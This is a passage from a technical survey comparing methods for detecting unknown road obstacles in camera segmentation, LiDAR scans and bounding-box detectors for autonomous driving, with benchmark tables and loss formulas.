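For some detectors, no useful threshold catches 95% of unknown pixels. In Shoeb and colleagues' survey, the detector LR has the best object-level F1 on the filtered Lost and Found dataset, at 72.6%, but its FPR95 there is 100%. LR relies on the Segment Anything Model, a general segmentation network that produces no mask for an object without a prompt. If such objects make up more than 5% of the unknown pixels and share the lowest score with the background, catching 95% means flagging the entire scored area. Open-set mIoU at that threshold would be zero,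 even though LR detects whole objects well at a higher one.

Shoeb and colleagues regard the Maximal Detection Margin, a measure from the *Maskomaly* paper, as a step towards showing how sensitive a detector is to its threshold.

### Is a loss of one or two points acceptable?

Chan and colleagues consider a one-point loss in segmentation accuracy acceptable given the much better detection, and they judge the trade favourable for safety. Shoeb and colleagues call the loss "highly undesirable" in many practical settings because ordinary objects are far more common than unknown ones. Rai and colleagues raise a similar concern, that a less accurate network might fail to identify a person crossing the road.

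The argument from frequency is strong, but it also applies to false flags, which occur whether or not an unknown object is present. In Chan and colleagues' measurements, false flags at an entropy threshold of 0.2 lower the original network's mIoU by five points and the retrained network's by three. This puts the retrained network about a point ahead, although it was about a point behind before flagging. At thresholds of 0.3 and above, flags lower either network's mIoU by less than a point, so the original remains slightly more accurate on known classes but finds fewer obstacles.

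Retraining is therefore easiest to justify when a vehicle needs a sensitive detector and the lost accuracy does not fall mainly on people and riders. A developer would have to check the scores for each class, because mean IoU doesn't show where the loss falls. Shoeb and colleagues point to the alternative of leaving the segmentation network unchanged and training a separate module to detect unknown objects. This preserves the weights that produce the ordinary labels, but pixels of known classes that score above the detection threshold would still lose their labels.

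## Training a separate outlier detector beside the segmentation network

Training a separate outlier detector beside the segmentation network can leave that network's weights and labels unchanged, because only the detector has to learn from outliers.

The designs differ in how much the detector shares with the segmentation network. Sharing more saves computation, but the detector then relies on features trained to distinguish known classes, such as road and sidewalk, rather than to detect an unknown object like a mattress on the road.

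### A second network

In 2018, Bevandić and colleagues built the detector most separate from the segmentation network, the two-output network that learned to tell road images from ImageNet photographs. It is a DenseNet-121, which has 120 convolutional layers in four blocks, and it starts with weights from ImageNet classification. A final layer turns the last block's features into two logits per pixel, known and unknown. They trained only this layer, the last block and the transition before that block, because they assumed the earlier features were already general enough.

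The main argument for a second network is that it never has to choose between road and sidewalk at a kerb, or between car and truck for a small van, so such ambiguity need not raise its outlier score.

Bevandić and colleagues tested it on WildDash, whose 156 test images include 15 "negative" ones, such as indoor scenes and pure noise. Five of the 15 are altered road scenes, which they considered too close to ordinary ones to count as unknown. The table gives AP in percent with and without those five. Random guessing would score roughly 7% without them and 10% with them.

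| Detector | Road images in training | Without altered scenes | All negatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | Cityscapes | 10.1 | 11.9 |
| Softmax confidence | Cityscapes, WildDash validation | 17.6 | 19.3 |
| Indoor classes | three road datasets | 69.2 | 54.7 |
| Second network | Cityscapes | 32.1 | 24.8 |
| Second network | Mapillary Vistas | 89.2 | 67.4 |
| Second network | Cityscapes, WildDash validation | 96.2 | 71.4 |

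The "indoor classes" detector is a segmentation network that also learned to label rooms, and it flags a pixel when an indoor class such as bathtub scores highest. It did well on indoor scenes but mistook parts of a picture of ants for road scenery. The second network recognised both as unknown, provided the road images it was trained on were varied enough. When those images came only from Cityscapes, it flagged every WildDash test image as unknown.

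These scores measure whether the network can recognise a whole image as foreign, which is easier than finding an object on a road. The same network almost completely missed animals pasted into street scenes until Bevandić and colleagues trained it on pasted boxes. Running a separate detector also roughly doubles the computation. Both the detector and their segmentation network are DenseNet-121s, but they couldn't share early features because segmentation training had changed them.

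### A second output on shared features

A year later the group moved the detector into the segmentation network. In *Simultaneous Semantic Segmentation and Outlier Detection in Presence of Domain Shift*, Bevandić, Krešo and colleagues (2019) attached two output heads to one set of features. One head assigns each pixel to one of the 19 classes, and the other estimates the probability that the pixel is an outlier. A single pass through the network produces both results. Where the outlier probability exceeds a threshold, "unknown" replaces the class label.

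The class head learns only from known pixels, but both losses train the shared features, so training the outlier detector can still change the predicted classes. To measure the effect, Bevandić and colleagues trained several designs with the same DenseNet-169 backbone on street images from Vistas, using pasted ImageNet boxes as outliers. The table gives mIoU on the WildDash validation images and AP for detecting animals pasted into them, both in percent.

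| Design | mIoU | AP on pasted animals |
|---|---|---|
| No outliers, softmax confidence | 49.1 | 6.0 |
| Second head | 47.4 | 46.8 |
| Uniform output on outliers | 46.7 | 41.7 |
| Extra outlier class | 45.6 | 33.6 |
| Separate yes-or-no output per class | 42.7 | 57.3 |

This is a fairer test of an extra class than the Fishyscapes experiment, because all the models compared use the same backbone. The extra class lowered mIoU by 3.5 points, compared with ten in the Fishyscapes experiment, though the outliers here were ImageNet objects rather than void pixels. The second head lowered mIoU by 1.7 points. Its mIoU was 0.7 points higher than that of uniform-output training, but this difference is less certain because Bevandić and colleagues do not report how much mIoU varies between training runs.

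Outliers can reduce accuracy through the shared features alone. The two-head network's mIoU was 47.2% when the outliers came from the labelled boxes and 43.7% when they came from whole ImageNet photographs, although its class head trained on no outlier pixels in either case. The backgrounds of those photographs contain sky, vegetation and road. Bevandić and colleagues think the boxes, which include less of this background, leave more of the shared features' capacity for segmentation.

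The second head produced fewer false alarms on object borders than uniform-output training, but it was more sensitive to poor images. On the WildDash benchmark, overexposure lowered the two-head model's mIoU by 35% and the uniform-output model's by 24%, because the second head tended to flag the whole picture as an outlier. Some of those flags may be useful to a vehicle whose camera is blinded by the sun, but they all count as errors in mIoU.

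### A trainable block on a frozen network

Liu, Ding and colleagues (2022), in *Residual Pattern Learning for Pixel-wise Out-of-Distribution Detection in Semantic Segmentation*, kept the shared features but froze them. Their method, RPL, starts from a trained DeepLabv3+ network. Just before its last layers, this network describes each location by 304 numbers, $z$. RPL adds a block that computes another 304 numbers, $r$, from the output of the frozen backbone. The frozen last layers, $h$, then run twice:

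$$f = h(z), \qquad \hat f = h(z + r).$$

The first result gives the ordinary labels, which $r$ cannot affect. The second gives the anomaly score, the energy of the logits $\hat f$. The block therefore learns a correction that lowers the existing classifier's logits for every class on unknown objects.

On known pixels, the loss keeps the second result close to the first. It is the cross-entropy between $\hat f$ and the label that the frozen network itself predicted, plus the squared difference between the two entropies. On pasted COCO objects, the loss is

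$$0.05 \times \max(0, -E(\hat f)).$$

Suppose the frozen network gives a mattress pixel a logit of 10 for road and about 0 for the other classes. The energy is −10, so the loss is 0.5. The loss is zero when the energy is zero, for instance when all 19 logits are about −2.9. Unlike the hinge energy loss, this loss has no margins to tune.

A further contrastive loss is meant to improve outlier detection outside cities. It uses whole COCO photographs as well as street images, and makes the block's features for known pixels similar to each other and different from those of outliers. On RoadAnomaly, adding this loss raised AP from 63.0% to 71.6% and lowered FPR95 from 30.7% to 17.7%.

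The next table compares RPL with two methods that retrain the same DeepLabv3+ architecture. The figures are AP / FPR95 in percent on the hidden test images.

| Method | Fishyscapes Lost and Found | Anomaly track | Obstacle track |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy training | 30.0 / 35.1 | 85.5 / 15.0 | 85.1 / 0.8 |
| PEBAL | 44.2 / 7.6 | 49.1 / 40.8 | 5.0 / 12.7 |
| RPL, frozen network | 54.0 / 2.3 | 83.5 / 11.7 | 85.9 / 0.6 |

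Freezing the network did not make detection worse here. RPL has the lowest FPR95 on all three test sets and the highest AP on two. Liu and colleagues also combined their block with each of the older methods. On the validation images of the anomaly track, this raised PEBAL's AP from 53.1% to 78.5% and entropy training's AP by two points. Part of PEBAL's gain may come from the size of the block, which has 30.9 million trainable weights, compared with 1.3 million in the layers PEBAL normally retrains.

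Sending the correction through the frozen classifier seems to improve detection. On the Fishyscapes Lost and Found validation images, Liu and colleagues obtained an AP of 56.9% when they added the block's output to the features, compared with 32.6% when they used that output directly as an outlier classifier. On RoadAnomaly, however, the two versions performed almost equally.

Freezing the segmentation network does not prevent false detections. At an energy threshold of zero, RPL wrongly flagged an average of 1,949 pixels per Cityscapes validation image, about 0.1% of the total. The average was 4,361 without the contrastive loss and 19,837 with three times the weight on outliers.

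On StreetHazards, Liu and colleagues attached the block to the frozen network from the DenseHybrid experiments and measured open-set mIoU, which counts missed objects and false flags as errors. Ordinary mIoU stayed at 65.0%, and open-set mIoU in the two simulated towns was 58.1% and 54.4%, compared with 46.1% and 45.3% for DenseHybrid. On average, these errors lowered mIoU by about nine points, down from about 17 with DenseHybrid. This improvement is much larger than the two points of ordinary mIoU saved by freezing the network.

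### Why a classifier estimates a ratio of densities

RPL changes the logits of known classes, but a detector can also learn to distinguish known from unknown features directly. In theory, this detector estimates how much more common a feature is among outliers than among known pixels.

Let $x$ be the features at a pixel. They have density $p_{\text{in}}(x)$ on known pixels and $p_{\text{out}}(x)$ on outliers, and a share $\rho$ of the training pixels are outliers. A classifier outputs $D(x)$, its probability that the pixel is an outlier. Its average cross-entropy loss is

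$$-\int \Big[\rho\, p_{\text{out}}(x)\ln D(x) + (1-\rho)\,p_{\text{in}}(x)\ln\big(1-D(x)\big)\Big]\,dx.$$

A flexible enough classifier can choose the best $D(x)$ separately for each $x$. Setting the derivative with respect to $D(x)$ to zero gives

$$\frac{\rho\,p_{\text{out}}(x)}{D(x)} = \frac{(1-\rho)\,p_{\text{in}}(x)}{1-D(x)},$$

and therefore

$$\frac{D(x)}{1-D(x)} = \frac{\rho}{1-\rho}\cdot\frac{p_{\text{out}}(x)}{p_{\text{in}}(x)}.$$

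The classifier's odds that a pixel is an outlier equal the ratio of its density among outliers to its density among known pixels, times a constant set by the share of outliers in the training pixels. Suppose a texture has a density of 0.02 among outliers and 0.005 among known pixels, a ratio of 4. The best output for that texture is an outlier probability of 80% if half the training pixels are outliers, but 17% if only 5% are. The constant doesn't change the ranking of pixels, so it matters only for the threshold.

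This makes the task easier because the classifier doesn't have to model the full distribution of street features. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a threshold on this ratio also catches at least as many outliers as any other rule that uses the same features and has the same false-alarm rate.

The guarantee applies only to the outliers in $p_{\text{out}}$. If these are pasted COCO objects, the ideal classifier is the best detector of them, but the guarantee does not cover how it ranks a real mattress.

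### Combining the ratio with a frozen network

*A Likelihood Ratio-Based Approach to Segmenting Unknown Objects* describes UEM, which applies this idea to a network built on DINOv2. Training has two stages. In the first, a decoder and classifier learn to label Cityscapes on top of DINOv2's frozen features. In the second, the whole segmentation network is frozen, and a three-layer module learns from pasted COCO objects. The module has two outputs per pixel, $\tilde p_{\text{out}}$ for outliers and $\tilde p_{\text{in}}$ for known pixels in general. The anomaly score also uses the largest logit of the segmentation network:

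$$s(x) = \ln \tilde p_{\text{out}}(x) - \ln \tilde p_{\text{in}}(x) - \max_k f_k(x).$$

Training applies a known-or-unknown cross-entropy loss to this combined score, so the module learns to adjust its output to the frozen logits. If the network gives a mattress a road logit of 9, the module's log ratio must exceed 9 for the score to be positive.

The published derivation of the formula is not rigorous in two places. It multiplies two estimates of whether a pixel is known as if they were independent, although both use DINOv2 features. For an ordinary softmax classifier, it also drops the normalising term because that term doesn't affect which class scores highest, but the term varies from pixel to pixel, so dropping it changes the anomaly ranking. The score is better understood as a learned ratio combined with the largest logit.

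The combination works well. The table shows AP / FPR95 in percent for a version whose segmentation classifier models the density of each known class. It lists results for that density, the module's outlier output and the full score, and also for the full score on two other backbones.

| Backbone | Score | RoadAnomaly | Fishyscapes Lost and Found |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | density of known classes | 64.8 / 28.3 | 15.0 / 40.7 |
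| DINOv2 | outlier output | 88.5 / 13.6 | 63.5 / 3.8 |
| DINOv2 | full ratio | 92.9 / 9.0 | 79.0 / 1.6 |
| CLIP | full ratio | 87.8 / 10.8 | 55.8 / 4.1 |
| Swin | full ratio | 65.4 / 28.0 | 43.5 / 18.9 |

The choice of frozen features matters about as much as the choice of score. DINOv2 detected unknown objects much better than Swin, although their segmentation accuracy was similar (mIoU of 82.8% and 81.6%). CLIP, which learned from images and captions, also detected them much better than Swin, despite having the lowest mIoU of the three (77.8%). This is probably because DINOv2 and CLIP were pretrained on larger and more varied collections of images.

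DINOv2 also improves older methods. With it, PEBAL reached 93.0% AP and 7.1% FPR95 on RoadAnomaly, slightly better than UEM. But PEBAL reached only 51.1% AP on Fishyscapes Lost and Found, so the backbone doesn't explain UEM's advantage on small obstacles. Retraining also reportedly reduced accuracy more with DINOv2 than with the original networks, which makes freezing more attractive for such models.

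### Allowing for thin evidence

A known-or-unknown classifier can be very confident about features that hardly occurred in training. Hölle and colleagues address this with a detector that estimates how much evidence it has. It reads features from the 21st of DINOv2's 24 layers and passes them through three small layers, which examine each location separately. The result is an amount of evidence for "outlier", $e_{\text{out}}$, and another for "known", $e_{\text{in}}$. The anomaly score is

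$$\frac{e_{\text{out}} + 1}{e_{\text{in}} + 1}.$$

With evidence of 200 and 50, the score is 3.9, close to the plain ratio of 4. With 0.2 and 0.05, the plain ratio is still 4 but the score is only 1.1. Adding one to each evidence value gives the parameters of a Dirichlet distribution, which is flat when there is little evidence. The loss rewards evidence for the correct answer and penalises evidence for the wrong one.

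For comparison, Hölle and colleagues trained a standard classifier on the same features and the same pasted COCO objects. The figures are AP / FPR95 in percent.

| Test set | Standard classifier | With evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Anomaly track | 92.6 / 7.7 | 94.2 / 5.8 |
| Obstacle track | 86.6 / 0.5 | 91.1 / 0.2 |
| Lost and Found, filtered | 73.7 / 6.6 | 80.9 / 1.2 |
| RoadAnomaly | 91.3 / 5.9 | 93.0 / 4.8 |
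| Fishyscapes Static | 92.9 / 1.2 | 95.4 / 0.5 |

The gain is largest on Lost and Found, whose boxes and pallets differ considerably from COCO objects. This is somewhat surprising, because the method pulls the score towards 1 on unfamiliar features, which a truly new object should have. Such an object can still rank well above ordinary road, which has a score near zero. The lower scores may help mainly by removing confident false alarms on rare known classes, the problem Hölle and colleagues set out to solve.

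The detector often misses tyres and parts of trailers because the cars and trucks in Cityscapes have similar parts. It also produces more fragmented detections than mask-based methods.

### Judging whole segments

Shoeb, Nayal and colleagues, in *Segment-Level Road Obstacle Detection Using Visual Foundation Model Priors and Likelihood Ratios*, applied the likelihood ratio to regions instead of pixels. Their detector, listed earlier as LR, had the best object-level F1 on both road-obstacle sets. It uses none of the driving network's features or labels. The Segment Anything Model generates a mask around each point in a regular grid, and the detector discards poor and duplicate masks. It then represents each remaining mask with 2,048 numbers from the model's mask decoder.

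The detector compares this description with 10,000 stored examples of free road and 10,000 of obstacles. It finds the five most similar examples in each set and calls the segment an obstacle if its average similarity to the obstacles is at least as high as its average similarity to the road. Shoeb and colleagues also estimated the density of each set with Gaussian mixtures and normalizing flows. The flows separated the training examples best but generalised worst, with an F1 of 62.7% on the obstacle track against 78.4% for the nearest-example method.

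The method uses a ratio of 1 as its threshold, which treats road and obstacles as equally likely, although Shoeb and colleagues present the method as needing no threshold. Obstacles are much rarer than road, so the rule leans towards false alarms, which they consider the safer error. In practice, false alarms were few. On the filtered Lost and Found dataset, the benchmark's measure of how accurately predicted segments cover true obstacles was 95.9%.

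LR can miss small objects that lie between the grid points or that Segment Anything merges with the road. Prompting only where a segmentation network is uncertain might find more of them, but it would miss obstacles that the network confidently labels as road.

Differences in training data also complicate the comparison with other detectors. The stored obstacles are real ones that a test vehicle recorded in cities and on highways, while most other detectors were trained on objects from COCO or ADE20K. Some of the advantage in F1 may therefore come from better outliers rather than from using whole segments.

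### The price of keeping the labels unchanged

The papers mostly report numbers of weights, not running times, so the delay on a vehicle has to be judged from the designs.

| Design | Extra work for each image | Change in mIoU |
|---|---|---|
| Second network | another full network | none |
| Second head | one small output branch | −1.7 points |
| RPL | a 30.9-million-weight block and a second pass through the last layers | none |
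| UEM | 0.8 million weights beside a network of 101 million | none |
| Evidence-based ratio | three small layers, if the vehicle already runs DINOv2 | none |
| Segment-level ratio | Segment Anything and a search through 20,000 examples | none |

The extra computation in Hölle and colleagues' method is negligible, as they claim, only if the segmentation network already uses DINOv2. A vehicle with a different network would also have to run the large version of DINOv2, which takes nearly as much computation as a full second network.

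A detector can also need more memory than its weight count suggests. RPL's correction has 304 numbers at each location of a half-resolution image. For a 2048 × 1024 camera image, that is 159 million numbers, or about 320 megabytes at two bytes each. The segment-level detector's stored examples take about 80 megabytes at the same precision, which is probably minor compared with running Segment Anything. Shoeb and colleagues expect a smaller, better-chosen set of examples to speed up the detector.

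Coarse features may make small objects harder to detect. DINOv2 produces one feature vector for each patch of 14 × 14 pixels, so a box measuring 30 × 30 pixels at full resolution covers the area of fewer than five patches. A module on top can sharpen the score map only as far as those few vectors still distinguish the box from the road.

Whether a detector on frozen features finds fewer unknown objects depends mainly on what those features already contain. RPL's large block had an AP of 58.0% on RoadAnomaly when used as a direct classifier on DeepLabv3+ features. Hölle and colleagues' standard classifier, which has three small layers on DINOv2 features, reached 91.3%. PixOOD, which uses DINOv2 without outlier training, reached 96.4% there but only 68.9% on the anomaly track, so training on outliers still helps on some scenes.

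The best retrained mask networks remain competitive. On the anomaly track, UNO has an AP of 96.3% and an FPR95 of 2.0%, compared with 95.6% and 4.7% for UEM, though UNO learned from more street images and a broader set of outliers. Freezing a small network whose features were trained only on street classes could limit detection considerably. With a MobileNet backbone, RPL still had an FPR95 of 20.8% on the Fishyscapes Lost and Found validation images, compared with 2.5% with the much larger WiderResNet38.

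## Laser scans and bounding-box detectors

A LiDAR scanner sends out pulses of laser light in a fixed pattern of directions and times their reflections. Each reflection becomes a point with three coordinates and a brightness. A segmentation network then gives every point a known label, so unknown objects get wrong labels, as they do in camera images. Laser scans also provide far less evidence for detecting these objects, since a mattress that fills thousands of camera pixels may appear as a few dozen points.

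The number of points on an object falls roughly with the square of its distance, because the beams spread apart sideways and vertically. A box that returns 100 points at 10 metres returns about four at 50 metres. An object cut from one scan and pasted into another at a different distance therefore has the wrong density. A realistic paste also requires removing the points hidden behind the object and placing the object's own points on the scanner's beams.

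Mosco, Fusaro and Pretto (2026), in *Learning to Identify Out-of-Distribution Objects for 3D LiDAR Anomaly Segmentation*, show how much work a realistic insertion takes. To make test scans, they place a 3D computer model on a flat surface and project the scene onto a grid that follows the scanner's beams. This removes hidden points and thins out the object to match the beam pattern. They then calculate the brightness of each point as

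$$i = \frac{\rho \cdot \max(0, -\mathbf{n}\cdot\mathbf{r})}{d^2},$$

where $\rho$ is the reflectivity of the material, $\mathbf{n}$ the direction the surface faces, $\mathbf{r}$ the direction of the beam and $d$ the distance. Yan, Bhanderi and colleagues (2026), in *DriveOSS*, object that even this procedure can't fully reproduce the reflections, gaps and noise of a physical object.

### The STU benchmark

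For *Spotting the Unexpected (STU)*, Nekrasov, Burdorf and colleagues (2025) recorded 70 sequences with real unknown objects, using a 128-beam scanner and eight cameras. In 68 sequences, the team placed objects such as buckets, chairs and surfboards on quiet roads. The other two show objects found in normal traffic. Nineteen sequences are for validation and 51 form a hidden test set. Scoring covers points within 50 metres and objects with at least five points.

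Unknown points are rare. *ReinSeg* (Zhang, Wang and Zuo, 2026) reports 87,499 among the 193.9 million scored points of the validation set, or about 45 in a scan of 99,000. Scoring points at random would give an AP of 0.05%. An FPR95 of 10%, which would be respectable on some camera test sets, means about 9,900 false positives per scan.

STU is a strict test for a void class. Nekrasov and colleagues examined the miscellaneous objects in their training data, such as bins and benches, and chose test objects of other kinds, so a void class can't succeed by recognising the kinds of object it was trained on. On the test set, the void class had an AP of 3.9% and an FPR95 of 78.6%. The largest logit of an ordinary network had an AP of 1.0%, and the disagreement among three networks had the highest AP, 5.2%. The networks were often confidently wrong, and one labelled a chair on the road "other vehicle".

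### Raising a patch of road

*Relative Energy Learning for LiDAR Out-of-Distribution Detection* avoids foreign objects altogether. Its Point Raise algorithm makes an outlier from the road in the scan itself:

1. Pick a random road point.
2. Collect all points within a random radius of 25 to 75 centimetres.
3. Pull these points horizontally towards the scanner, moving the farthest ones most.
4. Lift each point by a random height of 25 to 75 centimetres.
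5. Relabel the points as outliers.

Without the third step, the result would be a flat slab floating above the road. If $d$ is a point's distance from the scanner, and $d_{\min}$ and $d_{\max}$ are the nearest and farthest distances in the patch, the algorithm multiplies the point's horizontal coordinates by

$$\exp\big(-a\,(d-d_{\min})\big), \qquad a = \frac{\ln(d_{\max}/d_{\min})}{\gamma\,(d_{\max}-d_{\min})}.$$

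With $\gamma = 1$, the farthest points end up about as close as the nearest, so the patch becomes roughly an upright surface. The researchers use $\gamma = 2$, which roughly halves the patch's original depth, so a patch that spanned 10 to 11 metres then spans 10 to about 10.5 metres.

The raised patch keeps the same number of points, so its density is right for its distance. It also leaves a gap in the road a little like the shadow of a real object. But the points no longer lie exactly on the laser beams that recorded them, and a network could learn to detect this misalignment instead of the patch's shape, just as a camera network can learn to detect the edges of pasted objects.

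The detector adds a small branch of three layers to Mask4Former-3D, a mask-based network for laser scans. For $K$ known classes, the branch produces $2K$ logits, one set for known and one for unknown. The anomaly score is the logarithm of the ratio between the two sets:

$$s(x) = \ln \frac{\sum_{k \in \text{unknown}} e^{f_k(x)}}{\sum_{k \in \text{known}} e^{f_k(x)}}.$$

If a single logit of 7 dominates the known set and a single logit of 2 dominates the unknown set, the score is about −5. The loss is

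$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{known}}\big[\ln(1+e^{s})\big] + 100\;\mathbb{E}_{\text{outlier}}\big[\ln(1+e^{-s})\big].$$

Before weighting, a known point with a score of −5 has a loss of 0.007, and an outlier with the same score has a loss of about 5. The factor of 100 makes up for the scarcity of outliers. The loss depends only on the two sums, so the $2K$ logits together act as a known-or-unknown classifier. The score is therefore another estimate of the density ratio described in the previous section.

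The next table shows how training choices affected detection on the STU validation set. All figures are in percent.

| Outliers and training | AP | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|
| Unlabelled points as outliers | 1.5 | 38.3 |
| Point Raise, hinge energy loss | 5.3 | 20.7 |
| Point Raise, only the added branch trained | 4.0 | 31.6 |
| Point Raise, whole network trained | 10.7 | 9.6 |

Raised road patches worked far better as outliers than real unlabelled objects. Training only the added branch leaves the ordinary labels unchanged, but it more than tripled FPR95. On camera images, however, freezing the segmentation network did not worsen RPL's detection. One possible reason is that RPL's added block is much larger.

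LiON, an earlier method by Xu and colleagues, does use foreign shapes. According to the Relative Energy Learning paper, it takes them from ShapeNet, a collection of 3D computer models, and trains with a per-point penalty for abstaining, an idea related to PEBAL. On two groups of objects held out from the laser dataset SemanticKITTI, LiON has an AP of 44.7% and Relative Energy Learning 67.3%. This gap doesn't show that raised patches are better than inserted shapes, because LiON uses a different network, and the largest logit of a Mask4Former network reaches 53.9% on the same objects without any outliers in training.

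### From 10% to 61%

On the hidden STU test set, Relative Energy Learning had an AP of only 10.2% and an FPR95 of 21.7%. Five months later, *Neural Distribution Prior for LiDAR Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Li, Xiang and colleagues, 2026), from the same group, reported 61.3% and 3.3%. The new method still makes outliers from the road, but it shapes them with Perlin noise, a smooth random pattern used in computer graphics for natural-looking surfaces. In a patch of road, it lifts the 30% of points with the highest noise values by up to 40 centimetres and keeps the largest connected bump.

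Their method also multiplies the anomaly score by a learned weight. The small attention module that gives the method its name compares each point's logits with a stored pattern for each class, which should correct for the network being less certain about rare classes. AP on the validation set was 10.7% for Relative Energy Learning, 58.7% for the new method without this module, and 74.2% for the full method. Most of the gain must therefore come from the new bumps, an outlier weight of 10,000 instead of 100, or other changes in training. Li and colleagues don't separate the effects of these changes.

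They do separate the effect of unlabelled points:

| Outliers in training | AP on STU validation |
|---|---|
| Unlabelled points only | 2.1% |
| Unlabelled points and bumps, same loss | 11.0% |
| Bumps only | 67.1% |
| Bumps, plus unlabelled points with a milder loss | 74.2% |

Adding unlabelled points as ordinary outliers ruined a good detector. Li and colleagues explain that these points come from a few repetitive objects, such as bins, parking meters and lamps, which the network can memorise. The same points helped when trained with the milder loss, which is $\max(0,\, 0.9 - p)$ for an unlabelled point with predicted outlier probability $p$. This loss changes with the underlying score at a rate of $p(1-p)$, compared with $1-p$ for cross-entropy. When $p$ is 1%, these rates are about 0.01 and 0.99, so the milder loss pushes the score up much less. The network can therefore largely ignore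 unlabelled points that look just like a known class, which is probably why they stop doing harm. The target of 0.9 matters much less, since a target of 1 still gave an AP of 73.1%.

Finding whole objects remains difficult. On the test set, the new method found 26% of the objects with an overlap above one half, while Relative Energy Learning found 34%. The published scores imply that the new method produced about 1.5 false objects for each real object it found, compared with about 13 for the older method.

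### What void training costs in a laser scan

These papers measure accuracy by panoptic quality, which scores labels and object masks together. A predicted object counts as correct if its intersection over union (IoU) with a real one exceeds one half. For each class, the score is

$$\text{PQ} = \frac{\text{sum of the IoUs of correct objects}}{\text{correct} + \tfrac12\,\text{false} + \tfrac12\,\text{missed}}.$$

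If a scan contains ten people and the network finds eight with an average IoU of 0.9, misses two and detects two that aren't there, the score is 7.2 divided by 10, or 72%. The table gives the average score, in percent, over the known classes for four versions of Mask4Former-3D.

| Network | STU | SemanticKITTI |
|---|---|---|
| No outlier training | 52.7 | 60.7 |
| Void class | 27.0 | 48.0 |
| Relative Energy Learning | 49.0 | 59.1 |
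| Neural Distribution Prior | 52.4 | 59.4 |

The void class halved accuracy on STU and lowered it by almost 13 points on SemanticKITTI. This is stronger evidence against void training than the ten-point drop in the camera experiment, because the networks with and without the void class share an architecture and training data. The void class also has its own score in the detailed results (0.07% on STU), so it could compete with the known classes for predictions. It is unclear how much any such competition lowered accuracy, as it is for the camera network.

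Accuracy fell mainly for objects that a vehicle must not hit. On SemanticKITTI, the score dropped from 79.6% to 42.9% for people and from 93.5% to 74.4% for cars, while it stayed at 93% for road. The void points come largely from compact objects such as bins and posts, which in a sparse scan probably look more like a person than a road surface.

Relative Energy Learning's average score over 14 classes on STU fell by 3.7 points. Bicycles account for 3.4 of those points, because their score fell from 47.7% to zero. The researchers attribute this to fine-tuning on an STU sequence with very few bicycles. The results don't include a network fine-tuned on the same sequence without outliers, so the contribution of the raised patches is unknown.

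The Neural Distribution Prior average hides even larger changes in individual classes. Its road score on STU fell from 71.5% to 40.4%, while terrain rose from 30.8% to 65.1%. The artificial outliers, which are made of road, might have lowered the network's confidence on real road, but the road score on SemanticKITTI barely changed. The STU figures come from a single validation sequence, so they may reflect that street more than the method.

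### Detectors without outliers, and bad weather

Mosco and colleagues' detector, LIDO, uses no outliers in training. Training pulls the features of each known class towards a typical example and lengthens the feature vectors of known points. Points with short vectors, or with features unlike any typical example, get a high anomaly score. On the STU test set, LIDO's AP of 15.0% is better than that of Relative Energy Learning, but its FPR95 of 34.3% is worse.

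LIDO also loses accuracy on the known classes. Its mIoU is lower than with ordinary training by 1.6 points on STU, 3.7 points on SemanticKITTI scans and 12 points on nuScenes scans, which come from a coarser 32-beam scanner. A detector can therefore lose known-class accuracy even without outlier training, because it shapes the features for a second purpose.

Zhang and colleagues add camera images to a frozen LIDO network that they first adapted to STU. This raised AP on the validation set from 30.0% to 35.7%, still less than half of what Li and colleagues reach with the laser alone. When Zhang and colleagues unfroze the network, it labeled known objects better, with mIoU rising from 53.4% to 79.3%, but its detection of unknown objects at high recall became much worse, with FPR95 rising from 10.6% to 51.8%.

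STU contains only clear daytime scenes. DriveOSS, published in October 2026, adds night, cloud, rain and snow, with 12,661 scans from 52 scenes. Its annotators labelled both known classes and unknown objects in the same scans, so Yan and colleagues could measure open-set mIoU. They tested only methods trained without outliers. LIDO had the best open-set score, but flagging unknown objects lowered its mIoU from 41.0% to 23.0%. The overlap between its flagged points and the real unknown objects was 1.1%, so it flagged far more known points than unknown ones. No comparable results show whether training on raised road patches would help at night or in snow.

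### How a detector learns to overlook things

A bounding-box detector outputs a list of rectangles, each with a class and a confidence, instead of a label for every pixel. Anything outside the rectangles counts as background. During training, the detector proposes many candidate boxes and is trained to give each one the class of the annotated object it matches, or "background" if it matches none.

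If annotators leave a bin unlabeled in a training image, the detector is trained to classify a box around it as "background", which makes it less likely to report bins. Training with a void class instead teaches the network to flag the bin as unknown. An ordinary camera segmentation network that skips void pixels gets no training signal from the bin.

In *Out-of-Distribution Object Detection in Street Scenes via Synthetic Outlier Exposure*, Ilyas, Mütze and colleagues (2026) argue that this is why many detectors for unknown objects fail. These methods score each box that an object detector predicts to judge whether it contains something unknown. If the detector has learned to treat a mattress as background, it predicts no box to score, and the planner receives the same output as for an empty road.

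### Painted outliers for box detectors

Ilyas and colleagues therefore trained detectors to draw boxes around unknown objects. They asked ChatGPT for objects that would be unusual in a street and got a list of 90, from penguins to sofas. They then used Stable Diffusion to paint these objects into street images from the NuImages dataset, either on free road or in place of a known object. They fine-tuned existing detectors on these images, with one additional class for all the painted objects. The painted objects made up 16% of the labelled objects.

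The image generator often failed to replace the original kind of object. It painted another car in place of at least 1,307 of the 9,952 cars it should have replaced. Ilyas and colleagues checked every painted area with Grounding DINO, a second model that finds objects from a text description. They restored the photograph if it found the original kind of object, dropped the box if it found nothing, and otherwise tightened the box around the new object. Tightening raised AP on the obstacle track from 1.3% to 46.9%. AP for boxes is averaged over overlap requirements from 50% to 95%, so a loose box scores low even if it contains the object, and these figures are not comparable with pixel AP.

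The next table compares three detectors trained on the same street images. The first has no unknown class, so any box it predicts counts as a detection. VOS creates artificial outliers among the detector's features. This trains the detector to classify boxes but not to find new ones. The last column gives AP on the known classes.

| Training | Obstacle track: found / missed / false | Anomaly track: found / missed / false | Known classes |
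|---|---|---|---|
| Known classes only | 142 / 415 / 144 | 445 / 286 / 6,772 | 42.2% |
| VOS | 16 / 541 / 17 | 291 / 440 / 2,359 | 42.0% |
| Painted outliers | 474 / 83 / 471 | 419 / 312 / 1,222 | 40.6% |

On the obstacle track, training with painted outliers raised the share of objects found from 25% to 85%. On the anomaly track, the detector trained this way found slightly fewer objects than the one trained only on known classes, but produced less than a fifth as many false boxes. Ilyas and colleagues suggest that the anomaly track's web photographs differ too much from the training images in viewpoint and often show dense groups, such as flocks of sheep, while their own images have at most three outliers.

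Their best detectors reached an AP of 57.6% on the obstacle track, 29.4% on the anomaly track and 39.2% on Fishyscapes. The best earlier method, which prompts an open-vocabulary detector with text and uses no outlier training, reached 48.5%, 22.7% and 22.7%.

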